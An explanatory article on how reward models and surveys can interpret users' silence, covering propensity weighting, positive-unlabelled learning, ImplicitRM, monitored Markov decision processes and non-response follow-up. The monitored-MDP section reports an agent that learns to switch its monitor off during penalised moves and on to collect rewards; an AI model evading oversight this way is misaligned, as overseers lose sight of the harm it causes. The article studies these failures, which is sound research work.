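A programmer's not pressing Tab is fairly strong evidence against a code suggestion, but a user's not giving a chat answer a heart is almost no evidence about that answer. The programmer is also more likely to have seen the suggestion, which appears where they are working, than a chat user is to have read all of a long answer.

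Cursor's reward also reflects whether the programmer accepted a suggestion, not whether the code was correct. A correct suggestion that the programmer doesn't want is still distracting, and the penalty of 0.25 can account for that distraction without implying that the code was wrong. Using the same data to train a reward model for correctness would be a mistake, because a programmer may read a good suggestion and type their own version, or accept a faulty one and discover the bug the next day.

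Programmers can't react to suggestions they never see. When the model shows nothing, it gets zero reward, and the data don't show whether the programmer would have wanted a suggestion. Cursor's training method needs the model to vary its behaviour at random and learn from the results, which can reveal some of these missed opportunities. But if the model almost never makes suggestions in some type of code, it will collect very little evidence that it should start.

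## How should a reward model be updated when nobody has responded?

Cursor's reward counts an ignored suggestion as a mistake, Expert Intervention Learning counts an uninterrupted step as acceptable, and Kongsilp's assistant learns nothing from a user who leaves without responding. In the earlier example of 10,000 chat answers, users liked 8,000, but only 1% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied users reacted, so the designers have 80 approvals, 100 complaints and 9,820 silences. If a reward model can't distinguish between the answers, it will learn a single satisfaction rate, which will depend largely on how the designers count silence.

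| Rule | Calculation | Satisfaction rate learned |
|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as approval | (80 + 9,820) / 10,000 | 99% |
| Silence counts as disapproval | 80 / 10,000 | 0.8% |
| Silence is left out | 80 / 180 | 44% |
| Silence is left out, and each reaction is divided by its propensity | 8,000 / (8,000 + 2,000) | 80% |

Counting silence as approval gets within 19 points of the true figure only because most of the answers were good. If users had liked just 2,000 of them, this rule would still have given an estimate of 96%.

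Of the 9,820 silent users, 7,920 (81%) liked their answer. Each silence in this example should therefore count as an 81% probability that the user liked the answer, which no fixed label can express. Calculating that probability requires the propensities.

A softer rule counts silence as weak disapproval. Recommender systems apply it through weighted matrix factorisation, which gives every click more weight than every missing click. Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019) prove in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* that this method is biased unless every user is certain to see every item. In the example, designers who had only the approvals could get the correct average of 80% by giving each approved answer 496 times the weight of any other answer. But in the earlier version with two topics, where programming answers satisfy 90% of users and personal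 advice 70%, the same weight gives 82% for programming and 78% for advice. The average is still about right, but the gap between the topics shrinks from 20 percentage points to 4.

### Weighting the reactions people did give

The last row of the table uses inverse propensity weighting. If satisfied users react 1% of the time, each approval stands for 100 satisfied users, and if dissatisfied users react 5% of the time, each complaint stands for 20 dissatisfied ones. To train a reward model this way, designers divide its error on each answer by the propensity:

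estimated average error = (1/N) × sum over answers with a reaction of (error on the answer / propensity)

N is the number of answers, including those without a reaction. An answer with a propensity of 1% has a one in a hundred chance of entering the sum and is weighted by 100 if it does, so on average it counts once. The weights for active learning in Farquhar and colleagues' work follow the same idea, but the designers set those probabilities themselves.

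The method needs the correct propensity for every combination of answer and judgement, and none can be zero. Designers can partly check the propensities by adding up the weights, since the total should be close to the number of answers. If they wrongly assumed a propensity of 2% for satisfied users, the weights would add up to only 6,000, so they would know something was wrong. However, the alternative propensities mentioned earlier, 1.6% and 2%, would also pass the check.

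Small propensities also make the estimate noisy. If 80 approvals are expected, the actual number will typically differ by about nine by chance. Each approval stands for 100 users, so the estimated number of satisfied users typically varies by about 900. Dividing by the sum of the weights, as in the table, reduces the typical error in the satisfaction rate to between two and three percentage points. Saito and colleagues limit the noise by clipping, which replaces any propensity below a fixed minimum with that minimum. With a minimum of 2%, the approvals in the example would stand for 4,000 users instead of 8,000, and the estimate would fall to 67%. Clipping makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias, so the designer has to decide how much bias to accept.

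Doubly robust estimation, which statisticians developed in the 1990s, combines the weights with predictions. It starts from a predicted judgement for every answer, including those that drew silence, and uses the reactions to correct the predictions:

estimate = average over all answers of [prediction + (judgement − prediction) / propensity]

The correction applies only to answers that received a reaction. A judgement is 1 for approval and 0 for a complaint. In the earlier case where opinions didn't affect who reacted, the designers had 45 approvals and 5 complaints about programming, with a propensity of 1%, and 140 approvals and 60 complaints about advice, with a propensity of 4%. If they predict 60% satisfaction for both topics, which is much too low, the predictions add up to 6,000 satisfied users. The correction for programming is (45 × 0.4 − 5 × 0.6) / 0.01 = 1,500, and for advice it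 is (140 × 0.4 − 60 × 0.6) / 0.04 = 500. Adding both corrections to the predicted 6,000 gives the correct total of 8,000.

The method also works if the predictions are right and the propensities are wrong. If the designers predict 90% and 70%, the approvals and complaints on each topic cancel out, so the correction is zero. The method needs either the predictions or the propensities to be right, which is where its name comes from.

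That guarantee no longer holds when people's reactions depend on their satisfaction. Take the original 80 approvals and 100 complaints, and suppose the designers correctly predict 80% for every answer. They don't know that dissatisfied users react more often, so they use the overall reaction rate of 1.8% as everyone's propensity. The correction is (80 × 0.2 − 100 × 0.8) / 0.018, or about −3,556, which lowers the estimate from 80% to 44%. The estimate is wrong despite the correct prediction because the reactions the designers received were not typical of what users thought. With the correct propensities of 1% for satisfied users and 5% for dissatisfied users, the method would recover 80% from any prediction.

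### Learning from approvals alone

Many products record only favourable reactions, such as hearts, copied answers and accepted suggestions. Negative judgements are never recorded, so their propensity is zero and ordinary inverse weighting is impossible. Positive-unlabelled learning deals with data of this kind, in which some examples are known to be positive and the rest are unlabelled. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) explains that an example may lack a label because it is negative, or because it is positive and nobody labelled it. Medical records have the same problem, since a patient without a diabetes diagnosis may be healthy or may never have seen a doctor.

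Most methods assume that every positive example has the same chance c of getting a label, which researchers call "selected completely at random". Then:

P(label | answer) = c × P(positive | answer)

A designer can train a model to predict labels, treating silence as disapproval, and then divide its predictions by c. In the example with two topics, 0.9% of the programming answers and 0.7% of the advice answers receive an approval. If c is 1%, dividing by it gives estimated satisfaction rates of 90% and 70%. Even without knowing c, the designer can tell that programming answers satisfy more people, because dividing by a constant doesn't change the order.

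Meta's P[Love] is a model of this sort. The chatbot learns only from how P[Love] ranks answers, so the approach would be sound if users were equally likely to give a heart to every answer they liked. But they were more likely to give one to a goodbye than to an equally good answer in the middle of a conversation.

*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) lets the propensity e vary with the features of the example. Each labelled example stands for 1/e positives, of which 1/e − 1 are unlabelled. The method counts every unlabelled example as one negative, so for each labelled example it adds 1/e positives and subtracts 1/e − 1 negatives. With a propensity of 1%, the 80 approvals count as 8,000 positives. The other 9,920 answers start as negatives, and subtracting 99 for each approval leaves 2,000. The result is again 80%, this time without using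 any complaints.

The estimate is very sensitive to the assumed propensity. If the designers assume 2%, they get 4,000 positives and 6,000 negatives. If they assume 0.5%, they get 16,000 positives and −6,000 negatives, so they can at least see the mistake. Any assumption from 0.8% to 100% gives a possible answer, with implied satisfaction rates falling from 100% to 0.8%.

Bekker and colleagues also developed a method that estimates propensities and classes together. They tested it on eight datasets in which they hid labels themselves, with propensities between 0.2 and 0.8. It nearly always classified better than methods that assumed a constant propensity, which sometimes did worse than making no correction and treating every unlabelled example as negative. However, the new method had an important advantage because it was given the features that the propensity depended on. The propensity could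 also depend on something the data don't record, such as the user's mood, in which case even the more general assumption fails, according to *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024).

### How ImplicitRM works

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* applies this approach to chat assistants. The paper's method, ImplicitRM, learns from a favourable action such as copying an answer. It assumes that a copy requires two things:

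Y = Y* × T

Y* is 1 if the user likes the answer, T is 1 if the user is disposed to act, and Y is 1 if the log shows a copy. Saito and colleagues use the same product for recommendations, where a click requires that the user has seen the item and finds it relevant. Every answer then belongs to one of four groups:

| Group | Likes the answer (Y*) | Disposed to act (T) | Copy in the log (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
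| Positive and active | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative and active | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Positive and passive | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative and passive | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A copied answer must be in the positive and active group, but an uncopied one could be in any of the other three. ImplicitRM uses two small neural networks on top of a fixed language model. One estimates p, the chance that the user likes the answer, and the other estimates t, the chance that the user is inclined to act. Training alternates between two steps.

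In the first step, the program uses the current estimates to work out how likely each uncopied answer is to belong to each group. If p is 60% and t is 50%, the three possibilities have probabilities of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for negative and active, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for positive and passive, and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for negative and passive. They have to add up to one, so the program divides each by 0.7. In general:

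P(liked | not copied) = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

This gives 43%. If t were only 5%, the result would be 59%, almost the same as before the silence. Not copying an answer is therefore evidence against it mainly when people usually copy the answers they like.

In the second step, the program updates both networks. The preference network trains on the uncopied answer twice, as a liked answer with a weight of 43% and as a disliked one with a weight of 57%. The other network does the same with the probabilities of "active" and "passive". The new estimates then go back into the first step. (Like the SABL program for training a virtual dog, this turns silence into a probability, but SABL receives the propensities in advance.)

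The paper proves that if the group probabilities are correct, the training objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the objective the designers would use if they knew everyone's true preference. Suppose 100 people see an answer, 80 of them like it, and 5% of those 80 copy it. The four who copy it certainly like it. The formula gives each of the other 96 a 79% chance of liking it, which adds up to 76 people. The total is 80, the number who actually like the answer.

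### What the experiments found

The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets with explicit ratings. They split the ratings into "liked" and "disliked" at the median and hid part of this information to imitate silence. They then trained reward models on the rest and compared the predictions with the true labels. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

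| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as negative | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust estimation | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Best other method on each dataset | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Inverse weighting and doubly robust estimation did poorly partly because they need explicit negative feedback. The researchers had to adapt them by treating silence as negative feedback, which is the error ImplicitRM is supposed to avoid. It is fairer to compare ImplicitRM with the best of the other methods, most of which come from positive-unlabelled learning, and there ImplicitRM's gain is between 0.03 and 0.05.

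R² also makes counting silence as negative look worse than it may be for training. Suppose half of all answers are good, and users copy half of the good ones and none of the bad ones. A reward model that learns to tell good from bad perfectly will score good answers at 50% and bad ones at zero. Its R² is only 0.5, but it always ranks a good answer above a bad one, and many training methods need only that ranking.

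The researchers varied the share of liked answers that users copied from 10% to 90%. On UltraFeedback, the advantage in R² over treating silence as negative was about 0.65 when users copied 10% of the answers they liked, and 0.10 when they copied 90%. This is the expected pattern, because when feedback is rarer, more of the answers users liked get no response. But users of Meta's chatbot send hearts on only 0.1% of answers, far below the rates tested in this experiment.

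They also tested two versions of the method with parts removed. In one, an uncopied answer could never belong to the positive and passive group, and in the other, the propensity network stayed fixed. R² fell to 0.68 and 0.65 on PKU-SafeRLHF, and to 0.24 and 0.22 on HelpSteer. The paper's text and its table disagree about which change addresses which problem. If no uncopied answer can be positive, every copy counts as positive and everything else as negative, so the preference network has exactly the same objective as the simple rule in the table's first row. That version should have scored about 0.12 on HelpSteer, but neither version scored that low. Some of ImplicitRM's advantage may therefore come from tuning or another detail of the set-up instead of its treatment of silence.

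Finally, the researchers used the reward models to train two language models, and had another language model judge how safely the trained models responded to harmful requests. With Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B, replacing the simple rule with ImplicitRM raised the share of safe responses from 84% to 93% on HarmBench, from 90% to 97% on StrongReject and from 77% to 88% on WildGuardMix. The best other methods reached 91%, 94% and 84%. Qwen3-Instruct-4B improved similarly. These results are better evidence than R² that ImplicitRM ranks answers well, because the training method compares several answers to the same request. But refusing counts as safe in these tests, and the paper doesn't report whether the models also became less helpful.

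The simulated users in this experiment were also less likely than real users to copy harmful answers. PKU-SafeRLHF rates how harmful an answer is, so the simulation let users copy only answers less harmful than the median. A real person who asks how to get malware past antivirus software will copy the answer that explains it. Liu and colleagues found users praising models for not refusing such requests, and a reward model trained on those users' copies would learn to prefer harmful answers.

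### Why the data cannot settle it

ImplicitRM fits its two networks to the copies in the log, and the log depends only on their product:

P(copy | answer) = p × t

Suppose users copy a certain kind of answer 4% of the time. This could mean that 80% of them like it and 5% of those copy it, or that 8% like it and half of those copy it. Both would produce the same log, however many users there are. Bekker and colleagues describe this as a general limit of positive-unlabelled data. If any example can have any propensity (the chance of being labelled if it is positive), nobody can tell whether an unlabelled example has a low propensity or is probably negative.

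The alternating updates don't remove the problem. Suppose the program has reached the wrong explanation, with p at 8% and t at 50%, and four of 100 users copy the answer. The formula gives each of the 96 silent users a 4.2% chance of liking it, which adds up to four more people. That makes eight people in 100 who like the answer, so the estimate of p stays at 8%. The updates would also leave the estimates unchanged if they started from the view that everyone likes the answer and 4% copy it.

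This is why the condition in the unbiasedness theorem matters. The group probabilities are correct only if the program already has the right preferences and propensities, but it still has to learn the preferences. The theorem shows that the correct solution is consistent with the method, but doesn't show that training will find it.

Preference and propensity are interchangeable in the published equations. Swapping them does not change the predicted copies, and the training steps treat them the same way. Both networks also have the same architecture and read the same summary of the text. Apart from their random starting values, nothing in the method assigns one network to what people like and the other to how readily they act.

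The good results probably have to do with how the researchers simulated silence. They set the propensity, or chance of acting, to 0.5^(1 − Y*), which is 1 for a liked answer and 0.5 for a disliked one. They then hid or restored copies at random to reach the share they wanted. Propensity therefore depended on the true preference, while ImplicitRM assumes that the two are independent once the text is known. This mismatch does little harm by itself, because in this model someone who dislikes an answer never copies it, however likely they are to act.

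A bigger concern is that the formula may have given every liked answer the same chance of being copied, as it would if it used the two-valued labels that the paper's description suggests. That is the simple case of positive-unlabelled learning, in which even a model that treats silence as negative ranks the answers correctly. An equal chance leaves out the difference that motivates the paper, which is that people often copy good factual answers but rarely copy good conversation. It would also hide a swap of the two networks, because the most-copied answers would be the ones people liked under either reading.

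Designers can make the problem solvable with further assumptions. Bekker and Davis list several, and the easiest to picture is a group of examples known to be all positive. If designers are sure that users liked 500 answers and five of those drew a heart, the propensity is about 1%. They can apply that estimate to other answers if liked answers are equally likely to draw a heart everywhere. Where propensity varies, Bekker and colleagues suggest letting it depend on fewer features than the preference does. For example, it might depend on the topic and device type but not on the wording of the answer. Designers could then estimate the propensity for each combination of topic and device, but they would need a group of known positives, or a similar assumption, for each one.

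ImplicitRM could adopt this restriction by giving its propensity network less information. But the restriction has to be true, and it would have been false for Meta's chatbot, where the chance that a user left a heart depended partly on the wording.

### Unknown is not the same as zero

These methods concern a reward model that learns from a fixed log. An agent that learns while it acts can also influence whether anyone responds, for example by working where its owner can see it. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) represents this situation by adding a monitor to the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. The monitor, such as a homeowner or a sensor, determines whether the agent sees the reward.

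The environment produces a reward after every action, and the agent's task is to maximize the total of these rewards, plus any rewards or penalties from monitoring. The agent sees either a number or the symbol ⊥, meaning "unobserved". If a household robot spills water while its owner is out, it sees ⊥, but the spill is as bad as it would have been with the owner at home. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) makes this point about a human supervisor, who would still give the same rewards if they were present.

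This differs from a task with sparse rewards, such as a game that gives no points until the end. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) explains that in such a task the agent observes a reward at every step, but most are zero. A zero means that the step earned nothing, while ⊥ means that the agent did not see what the step earned.

Parisi and colleagues show what goes wrong when an agent treats an unobserved reward (⊥) as zero. In their example, an agent can move between three places, A, B and C. On a round trip between B and C, one move has a reward of 1 and the other −1, for a total of zero. On a round trip between B and A, the rewards are 2 and −10, for a total of −8. The agent observes its reward only when a monitor is on, and it can choose whether to have the monitor on at each move without penalty. If it counts ⊥ as zero, it can turn the monitor off for the −10 move and on for the move that earns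 2. It then calculates a gain of 2 for each round trip to A, although it actually loses 8.

They also ran experiments on a three-by-three grid, where an agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, a penalty of 10 for entering certain squares, and a penalty of 0.2 for each monitored step. The table shows what the agent learned.

| Treatment of ⊥ | What the agent learned to do |
|---|---|
| Count it as zero | Cross the costly squares unmonitored, then turn on monitoring to collect the reward at the goal |
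| Skip the update | Avoid the costly squares, but pay for monitoring at every step |
| Fill in a prediction from a reward model | Avoid the costly squares and reach the goal without monitoring |

An agent that skips the update learns nothing about how to behave unmonitored. In a version where it had to press a button to turn monitoring on, it moved at random whenever monitoring was off. The reward model in the third row averaged the rewards the agent had seen for each action in each square. It led to the best behaviour in every version, although learning took up to twice as long as for an agent that saw every reward.

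Parisi and colleagues prove that this method finds the best behaviour under three conditions. The agent must be able to reach every situation repeatedly, it must sometimes see the reward for every action, and the monitor must never show a false reward. The proof also assumes that the rewards the agent sees are typical of those it doesn't see. That holds if an action always earns the same reward. But suppose a chat assistant's answers earn +1 from satisfied users, who react 1% of the time, and −1 from dissatisfied users, who react 5% of the time. The average reward the assistant sees then approaches −0.11, while the true average is 0.6. Marking silence as unknown stops the agent from treating it as a zero, but doesn't correct the bias that arises when some users react more often than others.

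### Filling in what nobody has ever seen

A table of averages has no estimate for actions whose reward the agent has never seen. Larger systems use neural networks, which predict such rewards from similar cases. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested this with a simulated robot that waters plants. The robot earned 1 for watering a dry plant and lost 1 for watering a wet one, but it saw these rewards only in the left half of a room. It learned to water properly on both sides because a dry plant on the right looked much like one on the left.

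They then added cacti to the right half, with a penalty of 1 for watering one. The robot never saw this penalty and watered the cacti about as often as the other plants, even though the cacti looked different to it. Without feedback on the cacti, its reward model had made a confident but wrong prediction about them.

To make the robot more careful, the researchers trained 500 reward models from different random starting values. These models tend to agree about familiar plants and disagree about new ones. In the most cautious version, the program repeatedly drew ten of the models at random and improved the robot's behaviour according to whichever predicted the worst result. In a room where the robot had seen the rewards for ordinary plants and cacti but not for several new plants, an ordinary reward model led it to water one of the new plants about four times per episode, with large differences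 between runs. The cautious version cut this by about 80% and still watered the familiar plants. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* uses a similar approach, in which an agent tries new actions but becomes cautious about those that may never show it a reward.

This kind of caution has a downside, since the new plants might have needed water. It also protects only against a lack of data. If 500 reward models all learned from the 80 approvals and 100 complaints, nearly all of them would estimate an approval rate close to 44%, and their agreement would look like certainty.

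### Choosing without the propensities

Designers rarely know how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users are to react, but they may have some idea. The true odds of satisfaction equal the observed odds, here 80 to 100, multiplied by how many times more likely dissatisfied users are to react than satisfied ones. The table shows what different values of this ratio imply.

| Dissatisfied users are ... as likely to react as satisfied ones | Implied satisfaction rate |
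|---|---|
| one fifth | 14% |
| equally | 44% |
| 5 times | 80% |
| 10 times | 89% |

If the designers are confident that dissatisfied users are between one and ten times as likely to react as satisfied ones, the possible share of users who liked the feature narrows from 0.8–99% to 44–89%. Whether that is narrow enough depends on the decision. If they would withdraw the feature only when fewer than 40% of users liked it, they can keep it. If the threshold were 70%, they couldn't decide from this feedback alone.

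Bounds work better for comparisons. Suppose a second version of the assistant also gives 10,000 answers and receives 100 approvals and 80 complaints. If the ratio is the same for both versions, the second satisfies more people, whatever that ratio is. This is useful for training, which often depends more on which answer is better than on how good either one is. The assumption fails if one version encourages satisfied users to react, as Meta's chatbot did by saying goodbye.

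When a system has to act before anyone can narrow the range, allowing for a wider range is safer than relying on a single guess. The cautious method from the plant experiment could do this if its reward models were given different assumed propensities as well as different starting values. One might use a ratio of 1, another 5 and another 10. Their verdicts would then differ wherever they depend on how people interpret or use silence, and the system would avoid relying on those verdicts. But if the designers allow too wide a range, the system will avoid almost everything that users don't explicitly praise.

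More feedback of the same kind would leave the ratio just as uncertain. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, which treats reward modelling as a causal problem, recommends targeted interventions to make up for the limits of observational data. For silence, the most direct intervention is to ask a random sample of the people who said nothing for feedback.

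## How can a system find out what the silent think?

Survey statisticians faced this problem with postal questionnaires, which are cheap to send but easy to ignore. Hansen and Hurwitz, in *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (1946, reprinted in 2004), proposed a solution now known as two-phase sampling. Researchers post the questionnaire to everyone, draw a random sample of the people who don't reply, and send interviewers to that sample. They then combine the two groups in proportion to their size:

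estimate = share who responded × their average + share who stayed silent × average in the follow-up sample

For a chat assistant, the first phase is the reactions that users volunteer, and the second is a question to some of the silent users. In the running example, 10,000 answers draw 80 approvals, 100 complaints and 9,820 silences. Suppose the designers ask 400 silent users at random, all of them reply, and 323 are satisfied. Then:

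180/10,000 × 80/180 + 9,820/10,000 × 323/400 = 0.008 + 0.793 = 80.1%

The true figure is 80%, and the designers got this close without knowing any propensities. Pooling all 580 opinions would give 69%, because it would count them equally even though each surveyed user represents about 25 silent people and each volunteer represents only themselves.

As *Subsampling rules for item non response of an estimator* explains, the method is unbiased because the follow-up sample's average equals, over all the samples the designers might draw, the average of everyone who stayed silent. The variance of the estimate is:

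variance = σ²/n + W × (1 − θ)/(θ × n) × σs²

Here n is the number of answers, W is the silent share, θ is the fraction of silent users in the follow-up, and σ² and σs² are the variances of judgements among all users and among the silent. In the example, the first term is 0.000016 and the second is 0.00036, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the follow-up. Taking the square root of their sum and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 3.8 percentage points. The margin depends mainly on how many silent users reply, not on how many there are, so 400 replies would be about as informative if there were ten million answers. Halving the margin takes four times as many replies.

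Designers can also use the survey to estimate each group's propensity to react. If about 8,010 users were satisfied and 80 of them reacted, their propensity is about 1%. If 100 of the other 1,990 complained, theirs is about 5%. Designers can use these figures to weight later reactions until people's habits change.

The follow-up sample has to be random. Asking only about answers for which the reward model's predictions are least certain would bring back the bias of uncertainty-based queries. *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs* notes that without random selection, it is debatable whether the respondents still form a probability sample, in which everyone had a known chance of selection.

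### When the silent ignore the question too

Mather, Boulet and Brennan (2024) point out in *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* that the original method assumed everyone in the follow-up sample would reply. The table shows how the estimate changes if only 200 of the 400 silent users reply and satisfied users reply more readily than dissatisfied ones.

| Satisfied users are ... as likely to reply as dissatisfied ones | Satisfied users among the 200 replies | Combined estimate |
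|---|---|---|
| equally | about 161 | 80% |
| twice | 179 | 89% |
| three times | 185 | 92% |
| infinitely (only satisfied users reply) | 200 | 99% |

Houseman, in *Statistical Treatment of the Nonresponse Problem* (1953), gives a formula for this error:

error = share who did not reply × (average among those who replied − average among those who didn't)

In the table's second row, 89.5% of those who replied were satisfied, compared with 72% of those who didn't, so the error within the follow-up sample is 0.5 × 17.5, or almost 9 points. The designers can't calculate this error because they don't know the 72%. If they try the lowest and highest values that figure could have, as Houseman suggests, they get an overall satisfaction of between 45% and 94%. That range is wide, but much narrower than the range from the reactions alone.

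It can therefore be better to ask fewer people and try harder to reach them. If the designers asked 100 silent users and all of them replied, the margin of error would be just under 8 points, with no bias. In the table's second row, they ask 400 people, and bias alone puts their estimate 9 points off.

*The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey* (Smith, 2006) describes this approach in a large American survey. After about ten weeks, interviewers had completed 2,162 interviews, and 2,171 households had not yet taken part but might still agree. The researchers dropped a random half of these households and spent another ten weeks on the rest, along with some unfinished interviews. This brought in 650 more interviews. Each household from the follow-up sample counted double, to stand for one that the researchers had dropped as well as itself.

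The people interviewed late were more likely to have a degree, a full-time job and a high income, and to live in a large city. A survey that stopped after ten weeks would have had too few of them. But even professional interviewers can't persuade everyone. Smith cites two other surveys in which only about 40% of the follow-up sample took part, even though one changed its incentives and used its most productive interviewers for the follow-up.

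Late replies are an imperfect guide to what people who never reply would have said. In simulations by Mather and colleagues at Statistics Canada, people who answered only after telephone calls represented those who never replied better than people who needed less prompting. But weighting couldn't remove all the bias when something unrecorded, such as how busy people were, affected both whether they replied and what they would have answered. Houseman mentions cases in which early and late replies were much the same but the people who never replied still differed.

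The operator of a chat assistant has an advantage over a statistical office because it may have the whole conversation with someone who ignored its survey. Statistics Canada knew little about silent households beyond their location and type of dwelling. The operator can check whether the people who didn't answer had longer conversations or discussed different topics, and adjust for that, but it still won't know who was in a hurry.

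### Predicting the answers that nobody gave

Four hundred replies are enough to estimate an average, but a reward model has to score individual answers. For this reason, video platforms train a second model on survey replies to predict how everyone else would have replied.

YouTube's *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) describes surveys that ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and then explain why. A model trained on the replies predicts ratings for viewers who didn't answer. YouTube holds back some of the replies to check the predictions. As with the volunteered song ratings, this check shows whether the model works for people who answer surveys but can't reveal an error about people who don't.

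Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a method closer to two-phase sampling. Meta picks Facebook viewing sessions at random and asks viewers how well a video matches their interests, which yields thousands of replies a day. It weights the replies to correct for how it sampled people and for who didn't respond. Because replies are still scarce, Meta trains only a small model on them. The model's inputs are the main recommendation system's predictions, such as whether someone will like or share a video.

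Meta had previously inferred interest with a rule based on people's behaviour. When that rule classified a video as a match, viewers agreed 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the new model. The new model also found 66.1% of the videos that viewers considered a match, up from 45.4%. In a live test with more than ten million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. These are good results, but the training data and these measures came from the same kind of survey, so a bias in who replies could affect both. Meta lists reducing bias in how it samples and delivers the survey as future work.

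*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) shows how scarce survey replies can be. The video platform Kuaishou shows its one-question survey on about 0.5% of views, and people click on it less than 2% of the time, so it gets at most one reply per 10,000 views. The researchers gave these replies their own small set of parameters in the recommendation model so that the far more plentiful data on clicks and viewing time would not outweigh them. Satisfaction improved in live tests.

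They also checked the replies against how much viewers had engaged with the videos. Viewers who said they were dissatisfied with a video had engaged with it less than they usually did, and satisfied viewers had engaged more. So the replies aren't random clicks, although the check covers only the few people who replied.

### Ratings that record a refusal

Claude Code's session survey offers three ratings and a "Dismiss" button. According to Anthropic's documentation on monitoring, the program logs one event when the survey appears and another when somebody responds, and the two share an identifying number. An organisation that collects these logs can therefore distinguish four cases:

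| What the log contains | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Survey appeared, user gave a rating | The user's opinion of the session |
| Survey appeared, user pressed "Dismiss" | The user noticed the question and declined |
| Survey appeared, no response | The user ignored the question or didn't notice it |
| No survey | Nobody asked |

Knowing whether people dismissed a survey or didn't respond to it helps in deciding what to change. If most missing ratings are dismissals, people see the survey and don't want to answer it, so making it more prominent will only annoy them. If most are non-responses, showing it in a different place or at a different time might help.

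A rating doesn't show what went well or badly. Anthropic sometimes follows it with a separate request to look at the transcript, which the user can answer with "Yes", "No" or "Don't ask again". Transcripts can contain source code, and organisations with a strict no-storage agreement never see this request. The transcripts Anthropic receives will therefore probably include too little confidential work, even if the ratings are representative.

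Surveys have also spread to ordinary chat. Anthropic's *Create surveys for your organization* describes a feature that lets administrators at business customers show users a short card in a chat and review the combined answers. For individual users, Anthropic Interviewer is a research tool that runs inside Claude. Interviews can uncover reasons that a three-point rating can't. Anthropic uses the responses for research and to improve its models. Either tool could serve as the second phase for silent users if the people running it drew their sample at random.

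### Making silence easier to read

Designers can also change the interface so that silence has fewer possible meanings. The evidence for such changes is mostly indirect.

The simplest step is to record whether the person saw the output. If users never opened 4,000 of the 9,820 answers that received no feedback, the follow-up sample should come from the other 5,820. Kuaishou uses viewing time as a rough test and shows its survey only after someone has watched for seven seconds or half the video. This makes the replies better informed, but it excludes viewers who swipe away after three seconds, who may be the least satisfied.

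An easy-to-press "no opinion" button separates people who can't judge from people who won't reply. In the survey of 400 users, 179 reply that they are satisfied, 21 reply that they aren't, and 200 don't reply. If 100 of those 200 would have pressed "can't judge", only 100 remain unexplained, and the range for the share of satisfied users shrinks from about 49 points to 25. Kuaishou's survey has an "Uncertain" option for this reason. Li and colleagues argue that it reduces the noise from forced choices, but they report no comparison with a survey that lacks it. Some people may still press it just to save effort. *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, 2023) describes such shortcuts in surveys and labelling tasks.

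Designers might instead agree with users on what no reply means, for example "we'll assume this was fine unless you tell us otherwise". This works only for people who notice the message. Suppose 323 of 400 users are satisfied, and every dissatisfied user who reads the message objects, and no one else does. If 30% of people miss the message, 93% of the silent users are satisfied, compared with 81% of all 400. If 80% miss it, the figure is 84%, so silence is very weak evidence of satisfaction. Explaining what silence means may not help even when people notice, since telling teachers this in the Pac-Man experiment did not make their judgements more useful.

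Designers could also show half of the users only a button for praise and the other half only a button for complaints, but this doesn't solve the problem. With 5,000 users in each half, and the usual 1% of satisfied and 5% of dissatisfied users reacting, the designers get 40 approvals and 50 complaints, or 44% approval, the same as before.

Alternating the wording does help with a different bias, the tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests. A survey can ask half of the sample "Was this answer good?" and the other half "Was this answer bad?" If 10% of people say yes to anything and 80% of the rest are satisfied, 82% will say yes to the first question and 28% to the second. The two figures add up to 110% instead of 100%, and the extra 10 points are the people who always agree. Removing them leaves 72 satisfied users out of 90, or 80%. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues list this tendency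 among the problems of human feedback, but in 2023 they found no study that had measured such response biases in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### When a question is worth asking

Everyone who sees a question pays for it with some attention, but only the replies are useful. A simple rule is to ask when:

chance of a reply × chance that the reply changes a decision × benefit of the change > cost of the interruption

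Suppose a coding assistant is 70% sure which of two designs its user wants, and the wrong one would waste ten minutes. If the user answers 90% of such questions, asking saves 0.9 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.7 minutes on average, so a half-minute interruption is worth it. If the assistant is 97% sure, the saving falls to 0.27 minutes, and it should carry on without asking.

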